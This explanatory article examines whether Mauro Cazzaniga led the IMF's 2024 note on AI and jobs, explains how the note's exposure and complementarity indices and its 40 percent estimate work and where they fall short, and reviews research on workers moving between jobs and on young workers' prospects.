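# Mauro Cazzaniga and the IMF's research on AI and jobs

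## Who is Mauro Cazzaniga, and who led the IMF's 2024 note on AI and jobs?

Mauro Cazzaniga is a doctoral student in finance at the MIT Sloan School of Management and a former research assistant at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Washington organization that lends to countries in financial trouble and monitors the world economy. Most readers know the name from *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024; hereafter "the 2024 note"), an IMF study of artificial intelligence (AI) and employment published in early 2024. The 2024 note estimated that almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI. Cazzaniga is listed first of its eight authors, so readers may take Cazzaniga for a senior IMF economist who led the work.

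There is no public evidence that Cazzaniga led the IMF's 2024 note on AI and jobs. Its eight authors are listed alphabetically, several of the others held much more senior posts than he did, and no known document names a leader.

### Education and career

MIT Sloan's *Finance PhD Students* lists a bachelor's degree in international relations for Mauro Cazzaniga. VoxDev, a website where economists summarize research about developing countries, has an author page titled *Mauro Cazzaniga*, with an article dated March 20, 2025. The page lists a master's degree in economics from the São Paulo School of Economics, part of the Brazilian university and research institution Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV). It also lists work as a research assistant on AI and labor markets in the IMF's Research Department, and doctoral study in finance at MIT Sloan.

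The IMF does much of its own economics in its Research Department, whose director is also the fund's chief economist. According to *Silvana Tenreyro* (2026), the IMF's profile of the current director, the person in this role leads the fund's analytical work on the global economy, including monetary questions, trade and growth. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, who had joined in 2022, was director when the 2024 note came out. The news site Ada Derana reported his planned return to Berkeley in *Pierre‑Olivier Gourinchas to Step Down as IMF Economic Counsellor* (2026).

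Research assistants and economists are separate kinds of staff at the IMF. One official's CV on the fund's website lists both among the 190 people in the Asia and Pacific Department. In economics generally, assistants collect and clean data, run calculations and prepare charts for studies that economists design, and many do this for a year or two before starting a doctorate. IMF economists usually already have one. Florence Jaumotte, listed second on the 2024 note, completed a PhD at Harvard in 2000 and then joined the fund through its Economist Program, spending her first two years in two different departments, according to her CV, the IMF's *Florence Jaumotte*. Marina Tavares, listed last, completed a PhD at the University of Minnesota in 2011 and taught at a university in Mexico before joining, according to the IMF's *Marina Mendes Tavares*. Cazzaniga, by contrast, joined the IMF before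 starting a doctorate.

The sequence is clear enough, but the papers do not show when Cazzaniga's assistantship began or ended. Cazzaniga's first IMF paper, *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, October 2023), lists four of its five authors at the IMF and Cazzaniga at "FGV-SP", meaning FGV in São Paulo. *Exposure to Artificial Intelligence and Occupational Mobility* (Cazzaniga, Pizzinelli and colleagues, June 2024) gives Cazzaniga the same affiliation, as does co-author Carlo Pizzinelli's personal list of papers, *Flagship Publications*. On all three IMF papers, Cazzaniga's contact address is outside the fund, while the IMF economists use fund addresses. VoxDev's description of the assistantship is specific, and there is no reason to doubt it.

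No public source names the university that awarded Cazzaniga's first degree. Cazzaniga has no known IMF staff page, and there is no sign of a post as staff economist. A search for the name can also turn up Paolo Mauro, a former IMF deputy director, who is a different person.

### What the IMF does and does not stand behind

The 2024 note is a staff discussion note. The IMF publishes these to share policy-related analysis that its staff are still developing and to encourage comments and debate. The exposure paper and the job-moves paper are working papers, which present research in progress. The note is the more public document, with an executive summary at the start and advice to governments at the end. The working papers read more like drafts of journal articles, with a literature review and a section on data.

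Neither format states IMF policy. Both carry a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent those of the IMF, its management or its Executive Board, through which member governments oversee the fund. In the 2024 note, Cazzaniga and colleagues also take responsibility for any remaining errors.

A senior official must authorize each paper for distribution. Gourinchas, the fund's chief economist, authorized the 2024 note, and Jaumotte authorized both working papers. It is therefore imprecise, though not absurd, to write that "the IMF estimates" that 40 percent of jobs are exposed. Eight people made the estimate with guidance from Gourinchas, and the fund published it under its own name without adopting it as a position.

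### The case against Cazzaniga as leader

The only evidence that Cazzaniga led the note is that his name comes first. That is weak evidence because the names are in alphabetical order: Cazzaniga, Jaumotte, Li, Melina, Panton, Pizzinelli, Rockall, Tavares. Only one of the 40,320 possible orders of eight names is alphabetical, so someone almost certainly sorted them by surname.

Alphabetical order also seems to be the normal practice for staff discussion notes. Jaumotte's CV lists nine of them from 2013 to 2026, all with their authors in alphabetical order. Working papers don't follow this rule. In 2025, Jaumotte and five other economists wrote a staff discussion note on industrial policy, with their names in alphabetical order and Baquie first. The same six wrote a working paper on industrial policy that year with Machado Parente listed first, and another with a seventh colleague that listed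 Huang first. This sample covers only one economist's publications, but it is relevant because Jaumotte co-wrote the 2024 note.

Cazzaniga's rank also suggests that he did not lead the note. Jaumotte has headed the Research Department's Structural and Climate Policies Division since 2023, after a year as its acting chief. Giovanni Melina became a deputy division chief in the same department in 2023, according to the IMF's *Giovanni Melina Curriculum Vitae* (2025). Tavares was an economist in the department in October 2023, and VoxDev's *Marina M. Tavares* lists Tavares as a senior economist. The exposure paper lists Li, Panton and Pizzinelli at the IMF, and the job-moves paper lists Emma Rockall at Stanford University. The eight co-authors thank Gourinchas and Antonio Spilimbergo for "feedback and guidance". Spilimbergo had been the department's deputy director since October 2019, according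 to the IMF's *Antonio Spilimbergo Curriculum Vitae* (2022). It would be very strange for a research assistant to direct a project with a division chief and a deputy division chief as co-authors and the department's two top people as advisers.

The 2024 note is part of a longer line of research. In 2023 Jaumotte, Li, Pizzinelli and Tavares helped write a staff discussion note on digitalization during the COVID-19 crisis and its effects on productivity and labor markets. Jaumotte, Li, Melina and Tavares helped write a later one on skills and new jobs in the age of AI, which the IMF dates to January 14, 2026, exactly two years after the 2024 note. Cazzaniga is not credited on either one. The group was studying technology and work before Cazzaniga's first paper with them and continued after Cazzaniga left for MIT.

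If Cazzaniga did not lead the 2024 note, Jaumotte, Pizzinelli or Tavares may have. Jaumotte held the highest documented rank among the eight co-authors. Pizzinelli is listed first on the exposure paper, which supplied the note's central measure. Tavares was a corresponding author, one of the contacts for readers, on both working papers. But a division chief can be named on a project that someone else runs from day to day, and being a contact for a working paper is not the same as running a different, larger study. The co-authors' CVs do not help. Jaumotte's lists the note like any other publication, and Melina's describes it as work "with IMF colleagues". Melina's also lists talks in 2024 at the Bank of England, the Bank of Italy, the Joint Vienna Institute and elsewhere, but without titles, so they cannot establish who spoke for the note. Possibly nobody led the whole note, and several people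 ran a section each.

### What Cazzaniga contributed

Cazzaniga still played a real part in the research. Many research assistants receive only a line of thanks, but the IMF group repeatedly made Cazzaniga, an assistant, a full author.

The exposure paper is the first case. Its authors stand in the order Pizzinelli, Panton, Tavares, Cazzaniga, Li, which is not alphabetical, so the order probably reflects something about who did what. Fourth of five suggests a real but secondary part, and the corresponding authors were Pizzinelli and Tavares. This is also the paper that introduced the group's index of complementarity, a measure of how likely AI is to assist the workers in an occupation instead of replacing them. Other economists still use it. In a paper on generative AI and the labor market, Gardberg, Heyman and colleagues (2026) thank all five authors, Cazzaniga included, for sharing the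 underlying data. (They thank their own research assistant in the very next sentence, in the usual one line.)

Cazzaniga seems to have had a larger part in the job-moves paper. A footnote on its first page lists Cazzaniga and Tavares as corresponding authors, a role economists usually give to someone who knows the work well enough to answer questions about it. The same group did not give Cazzaniga that role on the exposure paper. Cazzaniga is also listed first of the four authors, but this is weak evidence because the names are again alphabetical. Four names ranked by contribution would fall in alphabetical order by chance once in 24 times.

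One section of the 2024 note examines how easily workers have moved between jobs with different prospects under AI, using survey data from the United Kingdom and Brazil. The job-moves paper, which came out five months later, examines the same question at length for the same two countries, and all four of its authors were among the note's eight. The most likely place for Cazzaniga's work in the note is therefore this section and the annex that explains its method. This is an inference from the overlap, since the note does not credit sections to individual authors.

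The strongest sign that Cazzaniga had a leading role comes from a fourth paper, which is not an IMF publication. *A Gender Lens on Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Cazzaniga, Panton and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the American Economic Association's *AEA Papers and Proceedings* in May 2025 and examines how AI's effects may differ for women and men in six economies. The same five people wrote the exposure paper, but here they are listed as Cazzaniga, Panton, Li, Pizzinelli, Tavares. This order is not alphabetical, since Li would come before Panton. Cazzaniga had moved from fourth place to first in about a year and a half. First place on a list that isn't alphabetical does not prove who led the project, but it is much stronger evidence than first place on one that is. Cazzaniga also co-wrote the March 2025 VoxDev article with Tavares, which presents the research on emerging and developing economies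 to a general audience.

Across the four papers, Cazzaniga appears as a junior researcher who took on more responsibility, mostly for studying which positions workers are in and how they move between them. The papers give no reason to credit Cazzaniga in particular with the other parts of the 2024 note, such as the model of income inequality or the index of how prepared countries are for AI.

### How one surname came to stand for eight people

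The misunderstanding starts with the recommended citation on the note's second page, which reads "Cazzaniga and others. 2024", followed by the title. This citation omits seven of the eight names, so readers who know the study only from a citation see only Cazzaniga's. Cazzaniga and colleagues also refer to the earlier note as "Cazzaniga et al. (2024)" in the job-moves paper.

Alphabetical author lists do little harm within economics, because economists are used to them and do not read much into first place. In medicine or computer science, the first author is normally the person who did most of the work, so a reader from one of those fields, or a journalist, will wrongly assume that Cazzaniga did. If he had not been on the project, the same note would be known as "Jaumotte and others", and readers would attribute it to a division chief.

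The label is ambiguous because it fits two papers from 2024, the January note and the June paper on job moves. These differ in subject and number of authors, so a careful citation needs the title. The label can also credit ideas to the wrong people. People often cite the January note for the distinction between jobs that AI may assist and jobs that it may replace, but its eight authors attribute that distinction to the exposure paper, as "the approach developed by Pizzinelli and others (2023)".

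## What do the IMF papers say about which jobs are exposed to AI?

In the IMF papers, office, professional and managerial jobs are the most exposed to AI, and farm and manual jobs are the least. A job is "exposed" if AI can do many of the things it requires. About 60 percent of workers in rich countries have exposed jobs, compared with 40 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries, because rich countries have more office and professional work. Exposed workers will not necessarily lose their jobs, and the IMF economists expect AI to help many of them.

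Later research mostly supports the ranking of jobs by exposure. The percentages are much less reliable, because they depend on the cutoff the researchers chose between exposed and unexposed jobs.

### How the exposure index works

The IMF economists started from an index that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021, which matches 10 applications of AI to 52 human abilities. *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) lists the applications: abstract strategy games, real-time video games, image recognition, answering questions about images, generating images, reading comprehension, language modeling, translation, speech recognition and recognizing instrumental tracks. The abilities come from O*NET, a US government database that describes nearly 1,000 occupations.

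A crowd-sourced survey scored how closely each application relates to each ability. Understanding speech, for example, scores 0.89 with translation but 0.37 with image recognition. The sum of an ability's ten scores gives its exposure to AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, memorization has an exposure of 0.84 and explosive strength 0.26.

An occupation's exposure is then the average exposure of its abilities, weighted by how common and important each ability is in the job. Work that consists mostly of reading, remembering and ordering information therefore scores high, and heavy lifting scores low. In a World Bank study that uses the same index, dancers have the lowest score and genetic counselors the highest (Demombynes, Langbein and Weber, 2025, *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*).

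### Will AI help the worker or replace them?

Felten, Raj and Seamans left this question open on purpose. Pizzinelli and colleagues tried to answer it with their complementarity index, which also draws on O*NET. They picked 11 of the database's 57 "work contexts", sorted them into five groups, and added a sixth component for training:

- communication: face-to-face discussions and public speaking
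- responsibility: for outcomes and for other people's health
- physical conditions: working outdoors and working close to others
- criticality: how serious errors are, how freely the worker decides, and how often
- routine: how little of the job machines already do, and how unstructured it is
- skills: the education, training and experience the job requires

The idea is that people will want a human in charge where mistakes are serious, and that long training gives an opportunity to teach workers how to use AI. The index is the simple average of the six components, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hand cutters and trimmers score lowest, at 0.31, and oral surgeons highest, at 0.78. Pizzinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the contexts using their own judgment. They recalculated the index leaving out one component at a time and concluded that none had too much influence.

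They then used complementarity to mark down exposure:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (complementarity − 0.31))

The hand cutter keeps all of their original exposure, and the oral surgeon keeps 53 percent of theirs.

Judges and clerks both work mainly with text, so both are highly exposed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has an exposure of 0.80, but the judge scores 0.70 for complementarity and the clerk 0.45. The judge's adjusted exposure is then 0.49 and the clerk's is 0.69. The judge's is lower because society is unlikely to let AI issue rulings unsupervised, even though AI can do as much of the judge's work as of the clerk's. In the real data, clerical jobs have the highest adjusted exposure of any broad group.

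The 2024 note sorts occupations more simply for its main results. It classes occupations above the median for exposure as high exposure, then divides these into high and low complementarity at the median for complementarity. Judges and lawyers have high exposure and high complementarity, while clerks and telemarketers have high exposure and low complementarity. Dishwashers have low exposure. The note does not divide the low-exposure group further, because complementarity matters little when exposure is low.

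Some occupations are hard to classify by exposure to AI. Pizzinelli and colleagues put surgeons in the low-exposure group, while the 2024 note gives them as an example of high exposure. One possible reason is that the note uses international job categories, which group surgeons with other specialist doctors.

### What the 60 percent consists of

Cazzaniga and colleagues applied this sorting to employment data from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. They write that they covered 142 countries, although their annex lists only 125 for the comparison of country groups. They estimate that almost 40 percent of workers worldwide are in high-exposure occupations.

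In the average advanced economy, 60 of every 100 workers are in jobs exposed to AI. AI is likely to assist 27 of them, and the other 33 are at greater risk of replacement. The remaining 40 workers are in jobs with low exposure. The table shows the same split for each country group.

| Workers out of 100 | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
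| Advanced economies | 27 | 33 | 40 |
| Emerging markets | 16 | 24 | 60 |
| Low-income countries | 8 | 18 | 74 |

Exposure varies widely within each income group, from about 46 to 78 percent among advanced economies and from about 4 to 46 percent among low-income countries. It depends on each country's mix of occupations. Nearly 30 percent of British workers are in professional jobs, for instance, while over 30 percent of Indian workers are in agriculture.

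Pizzinelli and colleagues used more detailed surveys from the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa to compare workers within countries. Women are more exposed than men in five of the six countries. In the United States, 68 percent of women and 51 percent of men are in high-exposure jobs. Women hold more of the clerical jobs that AI may replace, but also more of the professional jobs that it may assist. India is the exception because so many women there work in farming and other manual jobs.

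Education makes a bigger difference. In most of the six countries, about 90 percent of college graduates are in high-exposure jobs, compared with less than 20 percent of people who did not finish high school. But graduates are also much more likely to be in jobs where AI would help. In the UK, over half have jobs with both high exposure and high complementarity, against 17 percent of the least educated workers. The share in jobs at risk of replacement varies much less, from 26 percent of the least educated to 36 percent of graduates.

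Jobs at risk of replacement are spread fairly evenly across income levels, while jobs that AI may assist are concentrated among the highest earners. Earlier automation mostly threatened middle-income workers.

### Who gains in the UK model?

The 2024 note also models how AI could change incomes in the United Kingdom. It assumes that firms adopt AI as fully as they can, and that labor's share of national income falls by 5.5 percentage points, as it did between 1980 and 2014. In the first of three scenarios, AI does little to raise demand for high-complementarity work. Output grows by almost 10 percent, and wage inequality falls because high earners lose more of their tasks to AI. In the second, AI strongly complements workers in those jobs. Output grows about as much, but low-income workers lose 2 percent of their total income while those at the top gain almost 8 percent.

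The third scenario adds a large boost to productivity. Output then grows by 16 percent and everyone gains, from 2 percent for low-income workers to almost 14 percent for high-income ones. Wealth inequality rises in all three scenarios, because high earners own most of the assets that AI makes more valuable. The third scenario's gains depend on the assumption that AI adds nearly 1.5 percentage points a year to the growth of workers' productivity over the first ten years. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Kristalina Georgieva (2026), the IMF's managing director, wrote that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade. Her global figure is not directly comparable with one for British workers, but it suggests that the third scenario is optimistic.

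Cazzaniga and colleagues also built an index of how prepared countries are for AI, covering digital infrastructure, skills and labor policy, innovation, and regulation. Richer countries generally score higher, while low-income countries often lack the infrastructure and skills to benefit from AI.

### How much does the 40 percent figure tell us?

An occupation counts as exposed if it ranks above the median, so about half of all occupations are exposed by design. The 60 percent figure for advanced economies is the share of workers whose jobs are in that more exposed half. It does not measure how much of each job AI can do.

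The share of workers counted as exposed depends heavily on the cut-off. With the cut-off at the median, almost 70 percent of British workers and 41 percent of Brazilian workers are exposed. If only the top fifth of occupations counted, the figures would be 40 percent for the UK and less than 15 percent for Brazil, according to the exposure paper. The 2024 note itself uses more than one cut-off. Its UK model counts the top 30 percent of exposure scores, to allow comparison with earlier automation.

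Three months before the note came out, Pizzinelli and four IMF colleagues had already written that the index is "not apt to provide a headline figure" for how many workers are exposed in absolute terms. All five are also co-authors of the note, whose executive summary gives the 40 percent figure prominently. The note later explains that its measures are relative, but many readers will only see the summary.

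### Is a job the same in every country?

O*NET describes American jobs. Applying it worldwide means assuming that an accountant in Nairobi does roughly what an accountant in Chicago does. Pizzinelli and colleagues defended this assumption by arguing that job categories already capture many of the differences between countries. For example, a factory worker with hardly any machinery would count as a laborer rather than a machine operator.

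Newer evidence suggests that this defense is too weak. Lewandowski and colleagues used surveys from 53 countries that asked workers what they do at work, such as how often they read manuals, use spreadsheets or solve complex problems. They estimated exposure for another 55 countries. With the original index, exposure in the least developed countries is about 0.5 standard deviations lower than in the United States (a standard deviation measures how widely exposure varies among American workers). When they used each country's own tasks, the gap grew to 0.8. They conclude that the 2024 note overestimated exposure in low- and middle-income countries.

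They also found that differences in tasks within the same occupation explain 78 percent of the variation between countries, while the mix of occupations explains only 31 percent. The figures add up to more than 100 percent because the two effects partly offset each other. The 2024 note attributes most of the differences between countries to the mix of occupations, but its method assumes that each occupation involves the same tasks everywhere, which left little room for any other result.

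The new estimates also have a weakness, because many of the surveys from poorer countries date from 2012 to 2014 and cover only cities. Exposure has since risen in most of the rich countries with repeat surveys, so some of the gap between rich and poor countries may come from old data. Only a very large error would reverse the basic finding, though. Lewandowski and colleagues estimate that high-income countries have 26 percent of the world's workers but 59 percent of the most exposed quarter.

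Two other studies also give lower figures for poor countries. Demombynes and colleagues used the original index with much finer job categories, and found high exposure for 12 percent of workers in low-income countries and 15 percent in lower-middle-income ones, compared with the 2024 note's 26 percent for low-income countries. The choice of cut-off might explain the gap. Differences in how countries are grouped can't, because although the IMF's low-income group includes some countries that the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income, such as Kenya and Vietnam, the World Bank figures for both groups are well below 26 percent.

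ILO and World Bank researchers Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler used a different index in *Disruption without Dividend?* (2026). It scores nearly 30,000 work tasks by how far generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, could automate them. They found that about 32 percent of jobs are exposed in high-income countries and 15 percent in low-income ones. Globally, about 17 percent of jobs lean toward augmentation, where AI assists the worker, and 8 percent toward automation, for a total of 25 percent, compared with the IMF's 40 percent. The lower total does not refute the IMF's, because the two studies measure different things and the newer one excludes China, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on the definition of exposure.

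The studies also differ on who stands to benefit. In the 2024 note, the jobs that AI may assist are over three times as common in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Gmyrek and colleagues found that such jobs are spread much more evenly, and that rich countries differ mainly in having a higher risk of automation. The results probably differ because the IMF's index gives higher scores to jobs that involve long training and responsibility, while Gmyrek and colleagues counted jobs that mix tasks AI can do with tasks it can't. Under their method, shop assistants and drivers can count as workers whom AI might help.

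In Mali, only 12 percent of jobs are exposed, and 10 percent of the people in those jobs have internet access. Gmyrek and colleagues found that in poorer countries, workers at risk of automation are usually online already, while many who could benefit from AI are not. Poor countries might therefore feel the disruption before the gains.

Cazzaniga and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism in the 2024 note. They acknowledge that tasks can differ significantly between countries, and that their exposure figures don't account for infrastructure or the speed of adoption. They also hold the size of each sector and the content of each job fixed, so they consider the results more relevant to the short and medium term. These caveats are a fair defense of the note as a first estimate, but they don't make 26 percent a good estimate for low-income countries now that researchers have data on what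 people there do at work.

### What if people start to trust AI more?

The split between jobs that AI may assist and jobs that it may replace depends on what society accepts today. Pizzinelli and colleagues tested this by giving complementarity half its usual weight, as if people had become more willing to let AI work unsupervised. The gap in adjusted exposure between the two advanced economies and most of the emerging markets, which had almost closed with full weight, remained substantial with half weight. More trust in AI would therefore increase the risk of replacement most in rich countries, which have more of the professional and managerial jobs that complementarity protects.

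Attitudes may also differ between countries. Cazzaniga and colleagues suggest that medical advice from AI could be attractive in low-income countries with few trained doctors. The same occupation could be much better protected in one country than in another, but the index gives it a single score. None of this affects the 40 percent figure, which depends only on exposure.

### Does the ranking still fit the AI of 2026?

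The IMF was still using the figures in October 2026, when Georgieva wrote that "roughly 40 percent of jobs globally are exposed to AI" and linked to the 2024 note. She gave about 60 percent for advanced economies, but said it was too early to predict the toll on employment.

But the 40 percent figure doesn't measure how far AI has advanced since the note came out, because it depends on which occupations rank above the median for exposure. If AI became twice as good at everything, half of all occupations would still be above the median. The figure changes only if workers move between occupations or the ranking of occupations shifts.

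The ranking may still be fairly accurate. Lewandowski and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 across US occupations between the original index and a separate measure designed for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The two measures use different methods but rank occupations in nearly the same order, which is good evidence that the index was suited to the chatbots of 2023.

The index is weaker evidence for the systems of 2026, which can carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Pizzinelli and colleagues wrote that it covers only "narrow" AI, which includes language models but not software that thinks and acts autonomously and works with robots. Two of the ten AI applications behind the index are games, and none is writing software or operating a computer. The index may therefore understate the exposure of programmers, and of manual workers if robots improve.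 Nobody appears to have rescored it for current systems.

The complementarity scores have probably become more outdated than the exposure scores. A judge's protection comes largely from the seriousness of mistakes and the public's wish for a human decision, and that protection could last even if AI becomes very good at law. An economist's score depends more on communication, long training and unstructured work, and the last two protect a job less as AI learns to do more of it alone.

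## Can workers move out of the jobs that AI threatens?

University graduates can often move out of jobs that AI threatens, but workers without a degree have a harder time, especially in Brazil. This is the main finding of the job-moves paper, in which Cazzaniga and colleagues traced how people in the UK and Brazil changed occupations in the decade before generative AI spread. They also warn that graduates at the start of their careers may lose their usual route to better jobs if AI removes the junior office jobs where many of them begin.

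Evidence from 2026 suggests that young people in some countries are having more trouble getting into occupations exposed to AI. Nobody yet knows whether their later careers will suffer.

### How the study follows workers

The exposure paper shows who holds which jobs at one moment. To track moves between jobs, Cazzaniga and colleagues used the national labor force surveys of the UK and Brazil, which follow the same households for five consecutive quarters. Their data cover people aged 16 to 64, from 2010 to 2019 in the UK and from 2012 to 2019 in Brazil. They left out 2020 because of the pandemic. Unlike the British survey, the Brazilian one identifies only households, not individuals, so the team matched people in Brazil from quarter to quarter by their demographic characteristics.

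They used the exposure paper's three job groups: high exposure with low complementarity ("at-risk" jobs), high exposure with high complementarity ("assisted" jobs) and low exposure. About 34 percent of British graduates and 29 percent of Brazilian graduates were in at-risk jobs. Among people without a degree, the shares were 30 percent in the UK and 19 percent in Brazil, where 70 percent of non-graduates had low-exposure jobs.

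### How often do people change occupation?

In an average quarter, 11.9 percent of British workers and 34 percent of Brazilian workers changed occupation. Very few of them changed employer, and those who stayed with the same firm made up 10.7 of the 11.9 percentage points in the UK and 32.4 of the 34 in Brazil. This matters for workers whose jobs AI threatens, because a firm only promotes or transfers people it still wants to employ.

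The Brazilian figure is suspiciously high. Over a full year, 39 percent of Brazilian workers changed occupation, hardly more than the third who did so in a single quarter. Either the same minority moves repeatedly, or the survey often records an unchanged job under a new code. Cazzaniga and colleagues considered the second possibility and repeated the calculation with broader job categories, where such errors should be rarer. Brazil still had more switching than the UK. That supports the ranking of the two countries but doesn't confirm that a third of Brazilian workers change occupation every quarter. The researchers advise readers to focus on comparisons between groups rather than absolute rates.

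Graduates switch slightly more often than others. In the 2024 note, Cazzaniga and colleagues put the yearly switching rate at 43.7 percent for Brazilian graduates and 38 percent for other Brazilians. In the UK, they put it at 29.8 percent for graduates and 27 percent for others.

### Where do people in at-risk jobs go?

Of every 100 Brazilian graduates in at-risk jobs who change occupation, about 40 move to an assisted job, 10 to a low-exposure job and 50 to another at-risk job. About 38 percent of Brazilian graduates change occupation in a quarter. If those in at-risk jobs switch at this average rate, 15 in 100 move to an assisted job within three months and 4 to a low-exposure job. The other 81 are still in at-risk work, most of them in the same occupation.

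British graduates follow much the same pattern, which surprised the team because the two economies are so different. In both countries, graduates tend to move toward better-paid work.

The countries differ much more for people without a degree. Whatever group they start in, Brazilians without a degree are more likely than their British counterparts to end up in a low-exposure job when they switch. Many of these Brazilians have little schooling, but the gap remains among people who finished high school. Brazilians without a degree are also more likely to stop working altogether. From one quarter to the next, 89.6 percent of those with jobs keep working, compared with 96.3 percent of Brazilian graduates. In the UK, the figures are 97.7 percent for people without a degree and 98 percent for graduates.

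The team also ran a regression to separate the effect of education from the effects of age, sex and region. In Brazil, a degree raises the chance of switching into an assisted job in a given quarter by 11.4 percentage points, compared with a middle school education or less. Cazzaniga and colleagues put the UK figure at 2.26 points and conclude that a degree matters more in Brazil. Some of that difference must come from Brazil's higher switching rate. The UK estimate is also hard to check, because the table that should contain it repeats the Brazilian results.

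### Does moving pay?

The surveys also include wages, so the team could compare people who switched occupations with people who stayed. The table gives the approximate difference in their hourly pay growth over a year, calculated from the paper's coefficients.

| Move | UK | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk to assisted | +1% | +7% |
| At-risk to low-exposure | 0% | −1% |
| Assisted to at-risk | 0% | −6% |
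| Assisted to low-exposure | −1% | −6% |
| Low-exposure to assisted | +6% | +4% |
| Low-exposure to at-risk | +6% | +1% |

Cazzaniga and colleagues conclude that moving from a job AI threatens to one it assists raises workers' pay in both Brazil and Britain. The Brazilian result is convincing. The British gain is only about 1 percent and could easily be noise, since the sample is less than a tenth the size of Brazil's.

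A move that raises pay only slightly in the first year can still be worthwhile, because pay rises faster with age in exposed occupations, particularly for graduates. But the team found nearly the same rise among people who had not changed occupation during the year. Much of the growth therefore seems to come from gaining experience in an occupation rather than from switching.

### What if workers lose their jobs first?

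Most of the moves in the data were directly from one job to the next. A worker whom AI displaces may not have that option, and unemployment between two employers is associated with a pay penalty of about 11 percent in the UK and 3 percent in Brazil.

Brazilian workers who change occupation also risk becoming informal, meaning that they have no registered contract and therefore lack benefits such as unemployment insurance. About 42 percent of Brazilian workers are informal. Fewer than 20 percent of formal workers who change occupation directly become informal. After a quarter spent unemployed, the share is typically 30 to 40 percent, and it reaches 50 percent for some workers who move from an exposed job to a low-exposure one. Becoming informal is itself associated with a pay loss of about 7 percent. Cazzaniga and colleagues call the combination a "double blow" and consider it unlikely for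 workers who can change jobs without a period of unemployment.

The 2024 note found that, in both countries, recently unemployed people aged 55 and over were less likely than younger people to have work a year later. Older people who had lost an assisted job were also less likely to return to one. Cazzaniga and colleagues suggest several reasons: outdated skills, ties to a place, financial obligations that rule out a pay cut, and prejudice among employers. Firms also have less reason to train someone who will retire soon. The data do not separate these causes, and some older people may prefer to stop working.

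### What could AI do to lifetime earnings?

To estimate what all this could mean over a career, the job-moves paper calculates how much a new worker can expect to earn:

expected lifetime earnings = the sum, over every age, of (discount factor × share of people in each job group at that age × average pay in that group)

The discount factor makes later earnings count for less. Unemployed workers are a fourth group, with zero pay. Cazzaniga and colleagues then changed the shares or the pay in four deliberately extreme scenarios. In the first three, every at-risk job disappears.

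| Change in lifetime earnings | UK, degree | UK, no degree | Brazil, degree | Brazil, no degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk workers become unemployed | −24.1% | −28.5% | −29.3% | −33.6% |
| They move to low-exposure jobs | −6.6% | −2.7% | −6.5% | −2.2% |
| They move to assisted jobs | +4.0% | +10.8% | +5.0% | +11.4% |
| No jobs disappear, and pay in assisted jobs rises 10% | +6.9% | +4.9% | +5.8% | +3.9% |

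In a milder scenario, a fifth of at-risk jobs disappear. Half of the displaced workers never work again, and the rest find new jobs in the same proportions as in the past. Graduates lose 2.2 percent of lifetime earnings in the UK and 2.6 percent in Brazil, while other workers lose 2.4 and 3.1 percent. If pay in AI-assisted jobs also rises by 10 percent, both groups gain on average. Graduates gain 5 percent in the UK and 3.4 percent in Brazil, while other workers gain 2.75 and 1 percent.

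The heavier losses that the table shows for workers without a degree in the first scenario look doubtful. The team explains them by saying that more of these workers hold at-risk jobs, but the paper's own employment figures show that fewer do. In Brazil, only 19 percent of non-graduates hold such jobs, which pay them little more than low-exposure work, so it is hard to see how losing those jobs could cost the group a third of its lifetime earnings.

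The exercise also holds pay fixed except where a scenario changes it, but pay in shops and kitchens would probably fall if millions of displaced clerks looked for work there. The results cannot be used as a forecast, and the team presents them as an illustration of how the different channels work.

### The stepping-stone argument

The argument about young graduates appeared briefly in the 2024 note, and the job-moves paper develops it with more evidence. It has four premises:

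1. Many graduates start their careers in at-risk jobs, such as clerical work.
2. They move to assisted jobs in their 20s and 30s.
3. The first job helps them get the second, by giving them experience that employers want.
4. AI will reduce the number of at-risk jobs.

If all four are true, AI will make it harder for graduates to start work and to reach the senior jobs where it would have helped them.

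The surveys support the first two premises. Among graduates in both countries, the share in at-risk jobs falls steeply before age 40 while the share in assisted jobs climbs. People without a degree follow a weaker version of the same pattern, more so in the UK. But the curves compare people of different ages in the same decade rather than following the same people from 22 to 40, so some of the difference may be between generations. Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge this and say their data cover too few years to correct for it. The records of individual moves partly make up for this, since they also show people moving up from at-risk jobs.

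The third premise is the weakest, because the surveys can't show that the first job causes the later success. A graduate who spends three years as a paralegal may learn what a lawyer needs to know, or might have done equally well by going straight into a training contract and taken the paralegal job only because it was available. In the second case, losing the junior job would cost the graduate some income but would not block the career. The team is appropriately cautious and calls the stepping-stone reading "one likely interpretation".

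AI might also help workers move into more responsible jobs sooner. The 2024 note cites a study of customer support staff in which an AI assistant raised productivity most among the least experienced. If beginners learn faster with AI, firms could hire them directly into such jobs. However, a firm can also use the same tool to manage with fewer beginners.

The fourth premise was a prediction in 2024, and the surveys could not test it because they end in 2019. Cazzaniga and colleagues warn that workers' past moves between jobs were not a response to a technology that was changing the whole economy. AI could also create occupations that are not in the data. These would help displaced workers if they required skills similar to those used in the jobs that disappear, but not if they required the skills of people already in jobs that AI assists.

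### What has happened to young workers since?

The best support for the fourth premise comes from the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists at Stanford, reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. The title of their paper begins "No Widespread Displacement". Difficulty getting entry-level jobs, without mass layoffs, is what one would expect from the stepping-stone argument.

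France looks similar. The Banque de France, the country's central bank, found in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, while total headcount showed no clear drop. Firms that want fewer junior staff can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone, so people looking for their first job would notice the change before others.

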